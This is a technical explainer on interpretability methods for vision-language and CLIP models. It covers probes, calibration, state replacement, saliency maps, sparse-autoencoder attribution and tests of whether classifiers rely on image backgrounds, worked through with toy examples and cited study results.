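Suppose the probes detect no evidence in 16% of errors, and in 69% after the noise is added. They should detect nothing at least as often when evidence is missing as when noise has only weakened it. Errors with missing evidence can then make up at most 0.16 / 0.69 = 23% of all errors, so in at least 77% the evidence was there but the model didn't use it. Veikherman and colleagues report lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

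The noise may not expose every false positive. As with the gray photographs in the previous section, a probe could find "yellow" because the encoder recognized a banana, even if the encoder had lost the color. Noise also hides the banana, so the noisy image wouldn't reveal this mistake, and the true share could be below the bound.

An intervention gives some independent support. When the researchers increased attention from text tokens to the object, the models corrected 25.2% of the errors with detectable evidence and 12% of the others. Clearer pictures may account for part of this difference. Three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence remained, so finding evidence in the visual tokens doesn't mean that a simple intervention will make the model use it in its answer.

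### When the output hides what the model knows

A model might also use the visual information correctly and still give the wrong answer because its output is biased toward one option. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives options A to D scores of 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 1.0. If A gets about 2 extra points on every question, subtracting them lowers its score to about 1.0, and B has the highest score. A probe would do better than the model here only because the probe learned from labeled examples, which were not used to correct the model's output.

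Output calibration gives the model the same advantage. A researcher fits a small classifier to the model's answer scores on a separate set of questions, then uses it to correct the answers on new ones. The classifier's only input is those scores, so it can remove a preference for a particular answer letter but can't recover information that never reached them. If calibration closes the gap between probe and answer, the model had used the information but its uncorrected answers hid it. If the gap remains, a simple preference for certain answers doesn't explain it.

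A bias toward one answer can also make a model appear to have hidden knowledge. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) applied the logit lens to three models' wrong answers to yes-or-no questions from POPE. The true answer was the top word at some middle layer in 68 to 91% of these cases. But it appeared in at least 95% of the cases where the model wrongly said "no" and in fewer than 5% of those where it wrongly said "yes". A middle layer that leans toward "yes" regardless of the picture would give the same result. Separate percentages for each true answer reveal such a bias, which a single overall percentage hides.

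The same study tested the habit more directly by telling two models to say "yes" when in doubt. This corrected about 20% of their wrong "no" answers and almost none of their other errors. The instruction would also make some correct "no" answers wrong, and Zhang doesn't claim that it raises overall accuracy, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how much visual knowledge the habit was hiding.

### Comparing locations in two images

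The most careful use of calibration so far is in a study of questions about two images. In the experiments that Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, describes, the first image has one marked location and the second has four candidates, labeled A to D. The model has to choose the candidate that matches. There are three versions of the task:

- Both images contain the same four squiggles in different positions.
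- Two photographs show the same scene, and the model matches a point.
- Two photographs show different objects of the same kind, and the model matches a part.

The probe reads only the state at the position where the model answers, so it has no more information than the model has there. A second readout is given the correct locations and compares the visual tokens there, while the model would have to find those locations itself. The table gives accuracy differences for Qwen3-VL-8B in percentage points. The second column uses images without drawn markers.

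| Task | Probe minus calibrated answer | Location readout minus probe |
|---|---|---|
| Copied squiggles | +21.3 | +36.0 |
| Same scene | +2.6 | +5.8 |
| Different objects of one kind | −2.7 | +16.3 |

For squiggles, the model answered 41% of questions correctly and the probe 64%, and calibration hardly narrowed the gap. Information about the match reaches the answer position, but the model doesn't turn it into the right letter. For different objects of the same kind, the probe did no better than the calibrated answer. The visual tokens contain information about the match that never becomes readable at the answer position. The location readout is less informative for squiggles because it compares identical pixels and is already almost perfect at the encoder's output.

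Calibration also eliminated the probe's small lead over the answers of the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B on shapes with familiar names, so that gap wasn't real. The probe kept a 19-point lead over the 8B model's answers on those shapes, and a further control makes the answer format an unlikely cause. When given the name of a shape, the 8B model always found its letter. Zhang expected the model to reach about 82% on the full question, given its accuracy at naming the marked shape and at finding the letter, but it reached 63%.

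Other checks rule out simpler mistakes. With the answer format used, the model put almost all the probability on the four letters, and the highest-scoring letter nearly always matched its written answer. The probe's accuracy in the photograph tasks depended on the pictures, since it fell to at most 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when gray images replaced both.

Zhang tested whether the output depends on what the probe reads by removing that part of the state or multiplying it by 2 or 4. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points in either of two models. But edits to that layer had little effect in general. Even a strong push toward a particular letter switched only 3 to 4% of the squiggle answers, so the test might have missed a small effect.

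The same edits had no effect on the task with two photographs of one scene, where the 8B model answers 77% correctly. The model must have the information for that task, so the information probably reaches the output in another form. Removing what a probe reads can therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model uses the same fact. For squiggles, the many wrong answers that remain after calibration are better evidence that the model does not use the information than the failed edits are.

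### What a successful repair shows about the cause

Zhang also found attention heads that compare the two images, 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. Tokens of the candidates attend to the first image through these heads. Scrambling where the heads attend, while keeping their total attention to the first image the same, lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 points on squiggles and on photographs of the same scene. Doing the same to other heads lowered it by at most 7 points.

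Training then updated only the parts of these heads that determine where they attend, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, using 2,000 questions about different objects of the same kind. The table gives accuracy on new questions of that type.

| Trained part | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Selected heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
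| Attention in all layers | 79.2% | 72.8% |

The large gain shows that the models already held much of the information they needed, because a small change in attention made it usable. The gain is weaker evidence of which heads caused the errors, because training random heads produced most of it and training the selected heads added only 2 to 4 points. Before training, scrambling the selected heads hardly affected accuracy on this task, so the original models weren't relying on them for these answers.

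Zhang copied only the selected heads' attention patterns from a model with all layers trained into the original model. This recovered 35 to 51% of the gain in Qwen and 21 to 30% in InternVL, while copying random heads' patterns recovered at most 7%. Training all layers evidently improves the comparison partly through these heads. However, training only the selected heads lowered InternVL's accuracy on squiggles from 52.6% to 36.6%.

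### What state replacement establishes

When state replacement changes an answer, the copied state was enough to cause the change in that run, but the test doesn't show which property of the state was responsible. The ostrich experiment copied a whole vector, which contains the leg count and anything else that differs between the two pictures, including traces of the editing. The test also doesn't show that the state is necessary, since the same information may also reach the output through other states.

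A failure to change the answer can be even harder to interpret. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang copied states into failed questions from questions that the models had answered correctly, and at most one answer in 50 became correct. Zhang concludes that the readable signal in the middle layers doesn't drive the output. But each copied state came from a question with a different true answer. Suppose the model wrongly answers "no" to a question whose right answer is "yes". The copied state then comes from a question whose right answer is "no", so even if that state fully controlled the output, the model would still answer "no" and the test would show no effect. The result is therefore compatible with the copied state having a strong influence on the answer or none.

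Copying only part of a state makes the test more specific but can create a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. The researchers found that several common methods move states away from their natural distribution in practice.

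This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect what the later layers compute. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs don't. Grant and colleagues show with constructed examples that such a pathway can produce exactly the behavior a researcher predicted, and so seem to confirm a wrong account of how the model normally works.

Something similar may explain the one exception in *Encoded but Disconnected*. Replacing the output of a single head in InternVL3-8B with output copied from questions with a different true answer corrected 16 of 50 answers, while replacing a neighboring head's output corrected none. Random noise of the same size corrected seven, and a vector of zeros corrected five. The corrections therefore can't simply be a transfer of the right answer, and at least some of them probably come from disturbing the head.

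*Seen but Unsaid* shows how much an unnatural state can distort a result. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the first image in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy on squiggles by 17.4 points, but it pushed the length of the state vector outside its usual range on 49% of questions. On the other questions, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. Spreading the same amount of attention evenly over the first image kept the length within its usual range on 95% of questions, and accuracy on those still fell by 18.0 points. The second intervention is therefore much better evidence that the heads matter. But checking the length catches only some unnatural states, because a vector can have a normal length and still point in a direction that no real image produces.

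## One prediction explained four ways

When researchers apply several of these methods to the same prediction, the results can seem to contradict each other because the methods are used to answer different questions. The toy model below, constructed for illustration, is small enough to calculate by hand. Every method gives a correct result for it, but the results still disagree.

### A toy model with three patches

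The model computes a score for the text "dog" from a photograph with three patches: a dog, some grass and some sky. Each patch has a value, which is how strongly it points toward "dog", and an attention weight, which is its share in the final average:

score = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6

The table shows what different methods report about each patch.

| | Dog | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
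| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Contribution (weight × value) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Score after removing the patch | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Change in the score | −0.4 | +0.07 | +0.2 |
| Similarity of the final patch token to "dog" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

To remove a patch, the example blocks attention to it and rescales the other weights so that they sum to one again. Without the grass, the dog's weight rises to 2/3 and the sky's to 1/3, which gives a score of 0.67. The grass therefore contributes positively, yet removing it raises the score. With a for a patch's weight, v for its value and s for the original score, the change is

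change on removal = a(s − v) / (1 − a)

Removing a patch raises the score whenever the patch's value is below the score. The grass has a value of 0.4, which is above zero but below the average of 0.6, so it adds to the total but lowers the average, as a student's worst exam does. The contribution is the amount the patch adds to the 0.6, while removal gives the score without the patch.

The result also depends on how one hides the grass. If a gray square replaces it, keeps the attention weight of 0.25 and has a value of 0, the score falls to 0.5. A saliency map made with gray squares would therefore give the grass positive saliency, while blocking attention would make it negative.

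Real transformers are also hard to explain by giving each token one fixed weight. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer without position information can't compute its output by adding up such weights, except in trivial cases. Attention weights sum to one, so repeating a token doesn't change the output. Three dog patches would score 1.0 in the toy model, the same as one. The paper instead describes each token with two numbers, a value and an importance that sets its share of attention. In tests on text classifiers, this description predicted the output after up to ten words were removed, with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method.

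Tests of faithfulness can disagree about the toy model too. Suppose one explanation marks only the dog, and another marks the dog and the grass. Keeping only the marked patches gives a score of 1.0 for the first explanation and 0.8 for the second, so the first looks better. Removing the marked patches lowers the score to 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second, so the second looks better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that three common tests can reverse each other's rankings in this way. It attributes the reversals to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, such as what the explanation is taken to mean and which altered inputs count as evidence.

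### The heatmap, the plot and the probe

The last row of the table gives a similarity heatmap that is brightest on the grass. This could happen if the grass token picked up information about the dog in the last layer. As in CLIP, the model computes the score without the final patch tokens, so the grass token's similarity of 0.8 does not affect the score of 0.6. The heatmap correctly shows which final token most resembles the text, but it does not show that the grass produced the score.

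For the embedding plot and the probe, suppose the image embedding has two coordinates. The first is the score for "dog", and the second is +1 for outdoor photographs and −1 for indoor ones. The text vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the photograph's embedding is (0.6, 1), so their dot product is still 0.6. Four other photographs have embeddings (0.5, 1), (0.7, 1), (0.5, −1) and (0.7, −1).

Among these four, the second coordinate has a variance of 1 and the first a variance of 0.01. PCA's first axis therefore separates indoor from outdoor photographs perfectly and accounts for 99% of the variance. A probe for the setting also classifies all four correctly. But deleting the second coordinate leaves every "dog" score unchanged, because the text vector is zero in that coordinate.

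The plot shows what varies most among the photographs, the probe shows what can be read from their vectors, and the deletion shows what this score uses. A score for the text "outdoors" could depend entirely on the second coordinate. The example also relies on a dot product. With cosine similarity, deleting the second coordinate would shorten the image vector and raise the score from 0.51 to 1.

In trained networks too, a feature's share of the variance may not match how much the network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to detect an easy and a hard feature of its input. It detected both perfectly on new data, and its last step used both in the same way. Yet the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the layer before that step, and the hard one for about 5%. The top principal components showed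 clear clusters for the easy feature and no clear pattern for the hard one.

Disagreements between real explanations are harder to sort out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six saliency methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Some may come from poor approximations, but the correlation alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

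### The methods compared

The table gives heads and probes separate columns, because both analyze internal states but they answer different questions.

| | Embedding projection | Saliency map | Attention-head analysis | Probe | Similarity heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which inputs have similar embeddings? | Which pixels, patches or words affect this output? | What does each head add to this output? | Can a classifier read this property from the states? | Which patches resemble this text? |
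| Unit explained | A set of inputs | One output | One head, for one image or many | One layer, over a dataset | One image and one text |
| Depends on a chosen output? | No | Yes | Yes, when measuring effects | No | Only if the score uses patch similarities |
| Labels needed | None, except to color the dots | None | None to measure effects; descriptions to name heads | Many labeled examples | None |
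| Model access needed | Embeddings | Gradients, or only outputs if the method hides regions | Weights and internal states | Internal states | Patch tokens and the text vector |
| Cost | One forward pass per input, plus the projection | From two passes to thousands | One forward pass per image, plus one per ablation | One forward pass per example, plus training | One forward pass |
| Typical false conclusion | A wide gap means a large difference | The model used the object because the map covers it | A head that attends to a region must affect the answer | The model uses what the probe can read | The brightest patch produced the score |
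| Test that exposes it | Measure distances between the full embeddings | Hide the marked region, then random regions of equal size | Ablate the head, then random heads in the same layer | Change the property and check the output | Hide the bright region and rerun the original model |

### Attributing CLIP's score to components

Some studies combine several of these methods so that one supplies what another lacks. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's final class token, taken before the last normalization and projection. The autoencoder had 30,000 learned directions, or components, and used at most 64 of them for each image. To label a component, they collected the images that activated it most, embedded them with a second, smaller CLIP model and found the closest label in a list.

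These labels describe what a component represents, but not whether it affects a particular score. Dreyer and colleagues therefore estimated how much the similarity y would fall if they set the component's activation a to zero:

attribution = a × (∂y / ∂a) ≈ y − y(with a set to 0)

With a small simplification, the sign of the attribution depends on

cos(component, text) − y × cos(component, image)

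Suppose the image-text similarity is 0.30, and a component has a cosine of 0.10 with the text and 0.50 with the image. The result is 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.50 = −0.05, so removing the component raises the score even though it points toward the text. The same was true of the grass in the toy model. A component's similarity to the text, which Dreyer and colleagues call its logit lens score, does not reflect this effect.

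They tested the attributions on 5,000 ImageNet images by setting the ten highest-ranked components to zero one after another. The area under the deletion curve was about 17, compared with 20 when they ranked components by the logit lens alone and more than 25 for a random order. This is good evidence about the last step of the model, but it doesn't show how earlier layers produced the components.

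The researchers then looked for images that CLIP wrongly matched with a category and for components that contributed far more to those matches than to correct ones. After checking the results by hand, they had more than 220 failures of four kinds:

- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 76 involved words with more than one meaning, such as "crane".
- 57 involved misleading visual correlations.
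- 21 involved text printed in the image.

A longer description of the category helped CLIP separate true examples from false ones when the word was ambiguous, raising the AUC by 0.135. It made no difference when the problem was a visual correlation. This fits the diagnosis, since clearer text can resolve an ambiguous word but leaves a misleading cue in the picture.

### The skin-lesion case

Dreyer and colleagues also applied the method to WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for images of skin lesions. They trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions. Two of the most influential components responded to a red or pink hue, which the researchers interpreted as a background artifact. On average, these components accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output.

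To test this, they doubled the red channel of the test images. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Redder images therefore pushed the classifier toward "not melanoma". If the edit had just made the images harder to recognize, accuracy would probably have fallen for both groups.

For the repair, they took the difference between the average embeddings of images with high and low activation of one red component as a "red" direction. They then trained a new classifier on embeddings shifted randomly along this direction, so that redness no longer reliably predicted the diagnosis. Adding red to the test images now lowered accuracy on melanoma by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

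The experiment shows that the original classifier depended on redness. It is weaker evidence that the classifier depended on the background, because the edit reddened both the lesion and the surrounding skin. After the repair, the same red component counted in favor of melanoma, which the researchers consider valid if the component responds to the lesion itself. Reddening only the surrounding skin, and then only the lesion, would show whether the response comes from the background, the lesion or both.

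### Does a classifier rely on the background?

An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the background can combine the methods in the following order.

1. **Choose an output and a set of images.** For a classifier that confuses cows with horses, a suitable output is the difference between the two similarities. The images need outlines of the animals. An embedding projection can help find test cases, such as cow photographs that fall among beach scenes.

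2. **Change the background and keep the object.** *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a recipe for making training images that also works for tests: outline the object, fill the hole it leaves with an image generator, and paste an object from another picture onto the result. As a control, the engineer should also paste cows onto other meadows, because a visible seam could lower the score by itself.

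3. **Find out whether the background caused the errors.** A fall in accuracy isn't enough, as the results below show. Removing the background entirely is a useful additional check.

4. **Locate the influence.** A saliency map can suggest which part of the background matters. The engineer should then hide that part, using at least two fillers, and compare the effect with that of hiding random regions of the same size.

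5. **Examine internal states if a repair is needed.** Heads or components that carry the background's influence are candidates for removal, as in the Waterbirds repair. Random heads from the same layers serve as a control. A probe that detects meadows adds little here, since a good image model would represent the setting even if the classifier ignored it.

6. **Test again on new images.** The repair should reduce the effect of background swaps without lowering accuracy on ordinary photographs.

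The third step matters because changing an image collection often changes more than the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined a benchmark designed to measure reliance on backgrounds, which divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. But the researchers attributed almost the same share of errors to the background, 6.2% in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

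To attribute an error to the object or the background, they grouped similar patches and blocked attention to one group at a time in every layer, as in the toy model's removal step. They then mapped how much each removal lowered the similarity and checked whether the map overlapped more with the object or the background. On ImageNet, the method scores 0.181 for deletion and 0.418 for insertion, both better than Grad-ECLIP. But the map divides each drop in similarity by the sum of all the drops, which can distort it when some removals raise the similarity. In the toy model, the dog, grass and sky would get values of 3.0, −0.5 and −1.5.

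Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 categories in 20 kinds of setting. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, but by more than 50 points for some categories and hardly at all for others. An engineer who cares about cows therefore can't rely on the average. Shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of errors attributed to the background in most of the 18 models, so the test images should include small objects too.

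Removing the background can show whether a model needs it. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared OpenCLIP with a diffusion classifier, which uses an image generator to choose the label that best fits a picture. Without the background, OpenCLIP was 97.1% accurate, about the same as on the original pictures, while the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell to 81.3%.

Even clear reliance on the background isn't always a defect. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) cites an older experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong. A blurry animal in a meadow may be easier to recognize because of the meadow. Whether to remove the background's influence depends on whether it will be a reliable cue where people use the classifier.

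### When methods agree for the wrong reason

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a saliency map marks the background in 90% of cases where the model relies on it and in 30% of cases where it doesn't. A map that marks the background then triples the odds that the model relies on it. Two such maps with independent errors multiply the odds by nine. If the second map always makes the same mistakes as the first, the odds still only triple.

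Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found such a shared mistake in four gradient-based saliency methods. They trained some models to associate a hospital tag on hand X-rays with one age group. Other models ignored the tag; adding it moved fewer than 10% of their predictions to that group. All four methods still tended to highlight the tag in these models, so an analyst comparing the maps would have seen them agree, wrongly, that the models relied on it.

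The same methods had difficulty detecting a blurred background that a model relied on. In a study with 200 participants, people who didn't know what to look for failed to conclusively reject the faulty models using any of the three kinds of explanation tested. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of evaluating explanations and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some may reveal unknown cues.

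Saliency methods can share a mathematical flaw. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) analyzes methods that modify the rules for passing gradients back through the layers. In many of them, the product of the layers' matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. The map then looks much the same whichever class it is meant to explain, and comparing it with a map from another method with this flaw can't reveal the problem.

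PCA and sparse autoencoders also share a weakness, although they look like independent tools. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that both favor high-variance features, so both can miss a less prominent feature that the output depends on. Dreyer and colleagues face a related difficulty because they used one CLIP model to label the components of another, and they acknowledge that the labeling model may have its own misleading correlations.

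Methods that fail in different ways are therefore better used together. For the cow classifier, these could be a background swap and blocked attention. The model runs normally on the swapped image, though the swap may leave a visible seam. Blocking attention avoids the seam because the photograph stays intact, but it may produce unnatural internal states. If both methods change the score in the same direction, neither problem alone can explain both results.
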